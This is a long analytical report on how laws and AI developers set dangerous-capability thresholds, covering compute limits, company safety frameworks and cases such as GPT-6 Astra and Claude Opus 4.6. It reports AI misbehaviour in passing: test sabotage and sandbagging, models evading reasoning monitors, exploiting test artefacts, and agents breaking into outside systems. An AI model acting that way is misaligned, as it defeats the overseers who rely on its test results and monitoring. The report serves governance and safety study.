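California's SB 53 similarly requires state officials who review its definitions to consider whether developers can know before training that the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the result. No existing measure of dangerous capability does well on all three.

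It is hard for outsiders to verify how much computing power a developer used. Erben and colleagues point out that a company that rents out computing power might be able to confirm the amount without seeing the model. Outsiders without that access have to estimate it. When developers publish too little, Epoch AI estimates compute from a model's benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size can easily put a model on the wrong side of the 10^25 threshold.

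### Where compute misleads

Epoch AI's check also shows that compute tracks capability only loosely. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train but scored on benchmarks as if it had used 1.5 × 10^25. A Llama 3 model took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP but scored as if it had used 2.0 × 10^25. Both models are below the EU threshold but performed like models above it. Benchmark scores are an imperfect measure of ability, but these results support LawAI's warning that fixed compute thresholds go out of date.

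Distillation widens this gap, because the EU guidelines do not count the compute used to train the larger model that the smaller one learns from. Suppose a developer has the 405-billion-parameter model write 5 trillion tokens of private training text, then trains a 30-billion-parameter model on it. Writing the text takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and training the small model takes another 9 × 10^23. The total is about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU threshold, even though the larger model took 3.8 × 10^25 to train. New York's original distillation clause addressed this problem for models derived from ones trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Removing the clause made the law simpler but easier to avoid.

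Both laws count the computing power used for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward its successful attempts, but outsiders find it hard to estimate. Epoch AI gave no figures for OpenAI's o1 and o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it thought all three had probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues wrote that, of the companies with models specialised in reasoning, only China's DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training. They also found that capability had become less closely linked to the computing power used in initial training as developers relied more on later stages.

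Neither law counts the compute a model uses to answer questions after release. Bengio and colleagues report that letting models compute for longer before answering has produced particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. A customer who can pay for more compute may therefore get abilities from a model that tests that used less compute did not reveal, even though its training compute hasn't changed. More compute in initial training still improves models, so training compute is still informative, though less than it was.

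CERRE objects that a threshold based on a single number departs from the technological neutrality of the Act's original design. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* argues that compute does not equal capability or risk, and that FLOP is a flawed measure in itself. Cohere builds AI models, so it has a commercial interest in which models the rules cover, but the examples of distillation and longer answering times support its first point.

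### How many models exceed each threshold

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated were trained with 10^25 FLOP or more, and another 22 that it could not confidently rule out. The 33 included GPT-4, at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which newer models had already overtaken. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a GovAI forecast, estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028.

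The American threshold covers fewer models, but their number is also growing fast. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP. Its central projection was about 30 such models by the start of 2027 (about 10 in its cautious scenario and 80 in its aggressive one) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. These projections cover only notable models and do not separately count later versions built on the same training run, so regulators could have to deal with more releases than projected.

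Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a fixed level of capability. By that standard, the EU threshold was already too low in 2025, and the American one will probably be too low soon. The Commission can raise its threshold, but then even more of the efficient and distilled models would fall below it.

### Compute as a first filter

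Like the Frontier Model Forum, defenders of compute thresholds see compute as a first filter, not as a measure of danger. *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, another paper from GovAI, argues that compute is currently the most suitable metric for identifying models that deserve oversight and further scrutiny. On this view, models that cross a threshold should be tested, and the results should determine which safeguards they need.

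The EU rules mostly fit this description. The provider of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has to evaluate it, but can argue that it does not belong in the category. Including a harmless model wastes money on tests and paperwork, but does not keep the model off the market. California's duties are lighter, so a mistake there costs even less, particularly for developers below the revenue line.

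The argument is weaker for dangerous models that the filter misses, because they never reach the second stage. The EU can designate them, but it has to find them first. Under the 2025 guidelines, only compute triggers the duty to notify until the Commission adopts other criteria, so the provider of a highly capable distilled model may have no legal duty to report it. The European Commission (2025) announced that its research centre had published studies on using benchmarks and a model's reach to classify models. Benchmarks could identify some efficient models that a compute threshold misses, but general benchmarks would not show whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Showing that requires a definition of the dangerous capability and a test for it.

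## How developers define a dangerous capability

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a list of the abilities they consider dangerous enough to call for extra safeguards. Anthropic's list is in version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 8 July 2026. Google DeepMind's is in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI's is in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI promised in August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, to develop the framework further, but its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, still uses the framework's three categories of danger.

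Developers often revise these policies, so comparisons of them soon go out of date. METR's comparison of twelve companies' policies uses version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since rewritten.

Google DeepMind first identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm. It then sets the threshold at the smallest set of abilities a model would need for one of them. OpenAI also begins with a *threat model*, a description of how a particular kind of harm could happen, and looks for the abilities that would make that harm more likely.

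The companies' labels don't match. OpenAI's two levels are High, for models that make an existing kind of severe threat significantly worse, and Critical, for models that create a new kind with no ready precedent. Google DeepMind uses "critical capability level" for any ability that could lead to severe harm, and "tracked capability level" for some abilities that could lead to lesser but still significant harm. Its critical level for biological weapons is therefore closer to OpenAI's High than to OpenAI's Critical. Anthropic lists its thresholds without grading them.

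| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Two thresholds, for non-novel and novel weapons | High and Critical | One tracked and one critical level, which also cover radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Cyberattack | None | High and Critical | One critical level |
| Automated AI research | One threshold, with two ways to meet it | High and Critical | Two critical levels |
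| Loss of control or sabotage | One threshold, based on both ability and use | None; four research areas | One tracked level |
| Manipulation | None | None | One critical level, labelled exploratory |

### How much harm counts as severe

OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A cyberattack that cost $50 billion and hurt nobody would not meet this definition. OpenAI says it set the threshold high so that the worst risks get the most attention, and that its other safety measures deal with smaller harms.

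Anthropic focuses on larger harms than OpenAI does and gives no general figure. It uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. A footnote limits its threshold for novel weapons to those that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19, which is the closest it comes to a number. An attack that killed 5,000 people would clearly be severe by OpenAI's definition, but Anthropic's definition leaves it open to interpretation whether the attack would be catastrophic.

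Neither company uses these definitions for legal purposes. Anthropic addresses the definitions in laws such as California's SB 53 in separate documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with such laws in mind, notes that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

A risk threshold combines an amount of harm with a probability, and none of the three companies gives a figure for the probability. OpenAI looks for abilities that "meaningfully" increase the risk and for safeguards that "sufficiently" minimise it. Anthropic wants a strong argument that catastrophic harm won't become "significantly" more likely. Google DeepMind requires an "acceptable" level of remaining risk and lists factors for judging it, such as how well the safeguards work and how often people have attempted similar misuse. Because these terms have no numbers attached, two companies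 could apply the same one honestly and accept risks that differ by a factor of ten.

### Which dangers get a threshold

OpenAI is the most explicit about how it chooses. It tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria:

- there is a plausible path from the ability to severe harm;
- tests can measure abilities that closely track the danger;
- the harm would reach the level that OpenAI calls severe;
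- nobody could do the same thing, on the same scale or at the same cost, with the tools of about 2021;
- the harm would be immediate, or impossible to put right once it had begun.

OpenAI took these criteria partly from the framework published by Meta, another company on METR's list. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement meet them. OpenAI puts some other dangers in a lower class of "research categories", which it studies without setting thresholds. These include nuclear and radiological weapons, about which OpenAI would consult the US government because much of the relevant information is secret.

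The last criterion makes slow harms less likely to qualify. Google DeepMind has a threshold for models that could cause severe harm by systematically and substantially changing what people believe and do in high-stakes settings. It calls the research behind this threshold nascent and notes that harm from manipulation would develop more slowly than harm from its other categories. Persuasion was one of the four areas in OpenAI's 2023 framework, but the current framework neither tracks it nor lists it for research. Google DeepMind might therefore count a model that slowly shifted the opinions of millions of voters as dangerous, while OpenAI's framework has no category for it.

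### Biological and chemical weapons

The three companies agree most closely about weapons. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant subject. Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons also concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. The model must significantly help them both to make or obtain a weapon and to deploy it, and the weapon must have serious potential for catastrophic damage. Google DeepMind's threshold concerns people or groups with low to medium resources. The model must help them enough, in a set of reference scenarios, to add expected harm on a severe scale.

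Suppose a model can guide a chemistry graduate through making a known poison but can't help spread it. The model seems to meet OpenAI's definition, which requires only help in creating the threat. Anthropic could reasonably conclude that the model doesn't meet its definition, because someone who can't spread a poison can't cause mass casualties with it. Google DeepMind would have to judge how much extra harm to expect, which depends on how many people would try and how many of them could work out how to spread the poison on their own.

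Uplift also depends on the baseline. OpenAI measures uplift against unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measures it against a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic's baseline is the best AI models of 2023, which already included GPT-4 and Claude 2. Anthropic names no baseline for non-novel weapons.

A fixed baseline helps developers catch dangerous abilities that build up through a series of small improvements, which they could miss if they compared each model only with the one before it. It also keeps a model above the threshold when its rivals catch up, which the EU's category of systemic risk does not. However, a fixed baseline becomes harder to reconstruct over time. Testers who want a control group with only the tools of 2021 must find people who can ignore everything they have since learned from chatbots.

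The thresholds for more advanced weapons differ more. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top universities. With only the AI models of 2023, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists to design a new weapon and see it through to release. A model crosses the threshold if it can take the specialist's place. This definition depends on Anthropic's judgement that scarce expertise is now the main barrier. If the main barrier is instead practical laboratory skill, a model could replace the specialist's knowledge without making an attack much more likely.

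A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the most dangerous class recognised by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It also reaches that level if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it can carry out the whole process of engineering or synthesising a biological threat without human help. These threats include existing pathogens that governments regulate, so a model that could produce one of them on its own would be Critical at OpenAI. At Anthropic the same ability would fall under non-novel weapons.

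OpenAI prioritizes biological tests because biological weapons can do more damage than chemical ones, and it also uses the results as indicators for chemical weapons. This saves effort, but OpenAI could underrate a model that was unusually good at chemistry and mediocre at biology.

### Cyberattacks

OpenAI defines its cyber thresholds by what a model can do. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by running whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automatically finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities. It is Critical if it can, without human help, find *zero-days* (flaws unknown to the software's maker) of every level of severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks that use them. It is also Critical if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given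 only a general goal. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was the first model it had classified as Critical.

Google DeepMind's threshold specifies much less about the model. A model crosses it by providing enough uplift with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm on a severe scale, which also depends on the attackers and defenders. Even a model that is very good at hacking might add little harm if software makers first used it to find and fix flaws in their software. Google DeepMind expects automated defence to offset some of the danger, and gives this as a reason not to require the most expensive protection against theft for such models.

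Google DeepMind's wording is closer to what the public cares about, which is damage rather than skill, but it is harder to test. An evaluator can check whether a model breaks into a well-defended test network, but can't observe how many criminals would use the model next year or how fast hospitals would install their updates. OpenAI's wording makes a better trigger because two testers with the same equipment should usually agree about the result. Google DeepMind's questions are more useful afterwards, when a company has to decide how much protection the model needs.

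Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so an Anthropic model with Astra's hacking ability would not cross any threshold on that basis alone. The company's regular risk reports must cover the dangers in its list of thresholds and may cover others, including cyberattacks. Anthropic says the policy is only one part of its approach to safety and that its usage policy addresses other concerns.

Omitting cyberattacks makes some sense given how high Anthropic sets the bar for catastrophe, since most cyberattacks cost money and do not threaten civilisation. OpenAI's reasoning suggests that this does not justify the omission for the most capable models. OpenAI argues that a single actor with a Critical model could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems. It also worries that a model might break into OpenAI's own infrastructure or get around the monitoring it relies on to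 control every other risk.

### Automated AI research

The companies worry that a model that does AI research, though it harms nobody directly, would bring on every other danger sooner. Anthropic expects that automated AI research alone could make all the threats on its list develop very quickly, and OpenAI fears that new abilities would appear faster than it could find and manage the risks.

Anthropic's threshold formally covers any field in which very fast progress could threaten international security, including energy, robotics and weapons development. For now Anthropic tests only AI research, where it thinks models are probably strongest and progress is easier to assess. The threshold is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times their cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably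 involve automated research.

By dramatic acceleration, Anthropic means that AI capabilities overall advance at double the usual rate. Its example starts with a year in which developers use 3 times as much computing power as the year before and their algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Together these give a ninefold "effective scale-up", as if the developers had 9 times as much computing power and the old algorithms. At double the rate, they would make two years' progress in one:

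9 × 9 = 81

Doubling the baseline rate of progress gives an effective scale-up of 81-fold in a year, not 18-fold, because each baseline year's gain multiplies the last. In general, progress at *r* times the baseline rate gives an effective scale-up of 9^*r* in a year. An 18-fold scale-up would require *r* to be only about 1.3.

Doubling the pace of algorithmic progress alone would not meet the threshold. If automated researchers doubled that pace, algorithms would become 9 times as efficient in a year. With computing power still tripling, the total gain would be 27 times, which is 1.5 times the baseline rate. To reach 81 without faster growth in computing power, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in a year, which is three times their usual pace. Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double progress.

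The faster rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the increase, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further. Suppose human researchers are running out of good ideas and, without AI tools, the yearly scale-up would have fallen from a factor of 9 to a factor of 3. If AI tools keep it at 9, they have doubled the rate of progress, but Anthropic would still not consider the threshold crossed, because a steady trend gives no reason to expect a runaway one. This is a defensible choice for detecting runaway progress, but it means that AI could account for half the rate of progress without crossing the threshold.

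OpenAI's thresholds fall on either side of Anthropic's. A model is High if its effect, relative to 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher an excellent mid-career research engineer as an assistant. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that Astra had reached this level but its sister model Sol had not. A model is Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI make a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is making the progress from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks.

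OpenAI's Critical threshold, progress at five times the usual rate, is far higher than Anthropic's, which is a doubling of the rate. In Anthropic's example, a fivefold rate would turn a 9-fold yearly scale-up into one of about 59,000-fold. The two companies measure progress differently, so the comparison is rough, but a company could pass Anthropic's threshold long before OpenAI's Critical one.

Google DeepMind gives no figure. A model crosses its acceleration threshold when Google has used it to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than historical rates, so the threshold can only be crossed after the speed-up has happened. Its automation threshold can be crossed before any speed-up, when a model can fully do the work of any team at Google that is improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost. "Any team" presumably means every such team, but it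 could be read as requiring only one. Anthropic avoids this ambiguity by referring to its entire research staff.

Each company measures its models against its own researchers. A model might replace a team at one company and not at another, because the teams differ or one company has built better tools around the model. Outsiders can't observe most of these differences. Google DeepMind plans to use information about its own progress as well as formal tests, because it thinks no other group is likely to try much harder than Google to automate AI research. That information is probably the best evidence anyone will have, but almost all of it is internal to the company.

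### Loss of control and sabotage

The companies disagree most about models that act against the people in charge of them. Anthropic has a threshold for *misaligned* AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from what its developers intended. A model crosses it if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has at least a moderate ability to pursue goals on its own and to deceive. The threshold also requires that these features together make it plausible that the model could commit sabotage that permanently and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

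Anthropic expects this threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about whether they are safe. Like the EU's use-based tiers, the threshold depends on how people use a model, but it also depends on what the model can do. A model that only answers customers' questions might be below the threshold until engineers let it write most of their training code. A company can therefore cross the threshold without training a new model, by giving an existing one more responsibility.

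Google DeepMind's definition does not depend on how a model is used. Its tracked level for "stealth and situational awareness" applies to a model that can work out relevant facts about the setting it runs in and get around basic oversight. A model reaches this level when Google DeepMind *cannot rule out* that, without further safeguards, the model would significantly undermine human control. This reverses the burden of proof in the company's weapons threshold, which requires someone to show that a model would add harm.

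OpenAI sets no threshold for loss of control. It divides the problem among four of its research categories:

- acting over long periods without human direction;
- *sandbagging*, or performing differently in tests than in real use;
- surviving, copying itself and acquiring resources on its own;
- undermining the safeguards placed on it.

OpenAI keeps these abilities off its main list because they need more study before it can measure them rigorously, or because they are dangerous mainly in combination with other abilities. They still affect its decisions. For example, if a model is rated High or Critical in a tracked category and can also act alone for long periods, OpenAI requires a report on its safeguards against misalignment.

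Requiring that a danger be measurable is reasonable, but it gives the least formal status to dangers that are hard to test for, such as a model that sandbags by deliberately underperforming on tests. Google DeepMind's wording handles this better, because unclear test results count towards a model reaching the threshold. OpenAI itself seems to have found its categories too narrow. In August 2026 it wrote that the signs from its upcoming models called for a broader approach than its current framework, and it began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

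### Why the wording stays general

These definitions depend largely on inexact terms such as "significantly", "meaningful", "substantially" and "severe scale". Anthropic says AI is developing too fast for it to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It stopped relying on fixed tests in 2024 because they could miss new risks or trigger too early, and because its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. Google DeepMind similarly says that the science of assessing AI risk is still developing, so its assessments will often be partly subjective.

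A test that separates safe models from dangerous ones this year may be too easy for all of them next year, which is a good reason not to write a particular test into a policy. It is a weaker reason for leaving the threshold itself vague, because a company can state the result it is worried about and let its testers work out how to measure it. Anthropic and OpenAI did this for AI research, Anthropic by specifying a doubling and OpenAI by specifying a fifth of the time, but neither has done it for weapons. A company could say, for instance, that a model crosses the threshold if it doubles a novice's chance of making a known pathogen, and then change its tests as often as it liked.

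Developers still need judgement to apply a numerical threshold. Anthropic admits that its research threshold has been difficult to put into practice. In February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier version of the threshold, but added that ruling this out required more subjective assessments than it would like. Still, a number makes a definition easier to challenge than a vague phrase such as "significantly help" does. After Anthropic published its doubling rule, readers noticed that it could mean doubling either AI progress or researchers' productivity, and the company corrected the text within weeks.

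Anthropic recognises that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good risk assessment. It would prefer third parties to decide which developers must make a case for their models' safety, and whether each case is good enough. For now, staff at the company that wants to release a new model decide whether the word "significantly" applies to it.

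## How a developer decides a threshold is crossed, and what follows

Developers use *proxy tests* to assess whether a model would help a stranger make a biological weapon, because a direct test would require someone to make one. Proxy tests measure a safer ability that the dangerous one depends on. Experts then judge what the scores mean. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leaders decide.

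### Ruling out and ruling in

Proxy tests are better at ruling a capability out than at establishing it. A model that can't explain why a routine laboratory procedure failed probably can't coach a novice through growing a virus. Passing such a test shows that the model has one of the abilities a coach would need, but the novice might still fail for lack of equipment or practice. To establish the capability, a company would need a test closer to the real task, such as a study in which novices attempt harmless laboratory work with and without the model.

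OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the scores behind one such decision. OpenAI ran four tests of laboratory knowledge to decide whether Astra had reached the High level for biological weapons, and set an "indicative threshold" for each test based on human experts' answers.

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
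| Finding errors in published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Knowledge usually gained only by hands-on work | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The third test has 60 questions. Astra answered 38 correctly and declined 16, so it passed only because OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers. OpenAI does this because a model that has learned to refuse dangerous questions may still know the answers. This pass put Astra above the threshold on three of the four tests. As a precaution, OpenAI treated it as High, but said that laboratory studies might change the conclusion. It also suspected that two of the three tests Astra passed were close to *saturated*, meaning that models now do so well on them that the scores are no longer very informative.

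For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI used four harder tests and included results from versions of Astra without the usual training to refuse. Astra scored below the threshold on all four. One test asked it to predict how easily three bat coronaviruses would enter cells with receptors from 35 mammals, and its best score was 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75. OpenAI concluded that Astra did not need Critical safeguards for biology. But it said that setting a threshold had been difficult for three of the four tests, and it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. A different panel might have set the coronavirus threshold at 0.4, which Astra's score would have exceeded.

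A low score also rules out a capability only if the testers got the model's best work. OpenAI calls its results a lower bound, since better prompts, more training or longer runs might bring out more. Tests can also be flawed. In one that OpenAI has now retired, models had to pick out which of five proteins would bind to a target, and the instructions didn't mention that only one would. Some unfinished models inferred this from a variable in the test software whose name included "single_true". The finished Astra got none right, although its weaker predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.6%, so the test is weak evidence of a model's ability in biology.

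Sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test, is a deeper problem. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous subjects, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if it sandbagged covertly. Astra was following instructions in these tests, which is very different from sandbagging unprompted, but the result still weakens any argument that relies on a low score.

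Companies now act when they "cannot rule out" a capability, partly because proving or disproving it takes a long study. Good models pass the easier proxy tests, so those tests can't rule it out. During a longer study, the company would have to either hold the model back or release it without the extra safeguards. Companies also act without proof because unnecessary safeguards only inconvenience some biologists and use computing power, while missing a capability could lead to a great many deaths.

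One weakness of this trigger is that a company can rewrite its tests, which gives it a lot of control over how long it remains unable to rule a capability out. Once models saturate the tests, the company can't rule the capability out, so every new model counts as crossing the threshold. If the company then writes harder tests, it may be able to rule the capability out again. OpenAI had good reasons to replace two of its three Critical biology tests around the time of Astra, and it expects to change the methods and thresholds further.

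### Anthropic's precaution in May 2025

Anthropic was the first developer to apply its higher safeguards on this basis, when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Its policy then required level 3 safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this. It had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model but said it could no longer do so for Opus 4, so it applied the safeguards while it kept studying the question. It left the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 at level 2.

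One set of safeguards protected the model from theft, and the other made it harder to misuse. Anthropic had described its plans for both in October 2024. It planned to counter misuse with *classifiers* (AI models that screen prompts and answers as they appear), later checks of conversations, and a quick response to new *jailbreaks* (prompts that get round a model's refusals). Anthropic still released the new model to customers, with an extra filter on a narrow set of subjects.

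Precautions of this kind work only as well as the filter, and a company can be cautious about a threshold yet fail to notice that part of its response isn't working. According to a blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic later disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed at the time, and as a result raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though no higher than "low".

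### Claude Opus 4.6 and the AI research threshold

Nine months later, Anthropic faced the same uncertainty about its threshold for automated AI research. Under the policy then in force, a model crossed the first research threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic would then have to write an "affirmative case" setting out the most pressing risks from a model that pursues the wrong goals and explaining how it had dealt with them.

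On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, though ruling this out had become harder and more subjective. Anticipating this difficulty, it had promised when it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on the same day as the determination.

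Anthropic therefore did much of what crossing the threshold would have required while maintaining that the model had not crossed it. This was sensible, because the work on sabotage got done without anyone having to settle what counts as an entry-level researcher. It also made the official answer less important, because outsiders learn little from being told whether a model has crossed a threshold if the company takes nearly the same steps either way.

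The public version of the sabotage report omits text that Anthropic thought would help people misuse the model or reveal too much commercial information. Anthropic gave the full version to an internal "stress-testing" team and some outside reviewers, including METR (2026). In May, METR (2026) also reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about automated research. There, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or any weaker Anthropic model automating research was very low. METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion, though the conclusion may still have been right.

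Outside testers are also running out of difficult tasks. In June, METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly set an upper limit on what the model could do. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved before, and METR could not set a limit. METR still thought the model probably could not automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic. In a November update from METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

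By then METR had looked at Anthropic's research in much more depth. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold". METR was therefore more confident about the level of risk than about whether the threshold had been crossed, which is awkward for a policy that relies on thresholds to warn of danger.

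Readers can't easily judge for themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. That worry is reasonable if fast progress is the danger, but it gives a company the most reason to withhold the best evidence about this threshold.

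### GPT-6 Astra

Testers can establish a hacking ability more directly than a biological one, by giving a model real software in an isolated laboratory and seeing whether it breaks in. GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case so far of a company concluding that its model has a capability.

OpenAI was already worried about its models' hacking skills. Earlier in the summer of 2026, AI agents taking one of its cybersecurity tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks while it made its systems more secure.

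On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, the level for models that can attack well-protected systems without human help. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on internal tests over the previous few days and the opinions of experts. It paused only the internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

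OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release, because the model could do damage from inside the company. If the rule had applied only at release, Astra would have run on OpenAI's machines for weeks with the old protections.

Over the next three weeks, OpenAI collected more evidence. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test in which models try to build working attacks from 41 known flaws in V8, a program that runs code from websites. The score probably overstated its ability, because in one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one it remembered from 2024. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

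The strongest evidence came from attacks on real products. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, a goal and ordinary research tools. They watched for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack, but the experts found that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to that version, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

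On 28 August, OpenAI restarted a large training run that it had held back until new safety and security requirements were in place.

On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical and announced in the same post that its safeguards were sufficient for release. Nobody outside the company could therefore respond to the designation before OpenAI decided what to do about it.

The outside evidence on capability was more mixed than OpenAI's own. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving flaws in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's definition of Critical is about hardened targets, so the designation depends mainly on OpenAI's own tests. That is less worrying than if OpenAI had decided that Astra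 fell below the threshold, since the stricter label brought delays, extra computing costs and restrictions on what OpenAI could sell.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. The framework's test was whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, both from people misusing the model and from the model taking harmful actions nobody had authorised.

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. On one set of cyber jailbreaks, it refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, not counting the classifiers and other filters around the model. OpenAI also limited who could use Astra's most dangerous skills. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* explains that the general version will review and patch code but will refuse to write a working attack to prove that a flaw is real. A small group of testers got fuller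 access first, and other defenders were to get it later through a program called Daybreak Blue.

This restriction matters because, in OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept attacks with its ordinary settings and 92% with Daybreak Blue. It also makes vetting customers a central part of the safeguards, since someone who took over an approved account would get most of what the restriction is meant to withhold. OpenAI lists compromised accounts among the threats it plans for.

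To guard against unauthorised actions, OpenAI added a monitor that reads Astra's reasoning, watches its actions and can stop a task. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol because it has more control over what appears in its reasoning. In tests where OpenAI told Astra to commit sabotage secretly, it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors. The monitor also runs while Astra is acting, so some harm may happen before the monitor intervenes. OpenAI's case for release therefore relies heavily on Astra being less inclined to misbehave. The company's tests support this, but six days after the release it amended the system card to stress that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

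Outside organizations tested parts of the safeguards. Four private firms looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that the protected version refused 82.9% of the biological requests it should have refused. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. But the institute could not complete its tests of Astra working as an agent, and it made no claim about how well monitoring works overall.

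OpenAI, not these organisations, decided whether the safeguards were good enough. Its staff wrote an internal report, the Safety Advisory Group made its recommendation, and the leadership judged the safeguards sufficient. The published card summarises that report and leaves out details that might help attackers. OpenAI took the threshold seriously. It acted before it was sure, slowed its own work and published unfavourable results. But no figure defines "sufficiently", so even a reader with the full report could not check the leadership's judgement against a standard.

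### Mythos, restricted without a threshold

Anthropic reached a similar result without a cyber threshold. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, for defensive security work. In November it released one underlying model under two names, as *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* explains. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos 5.2.

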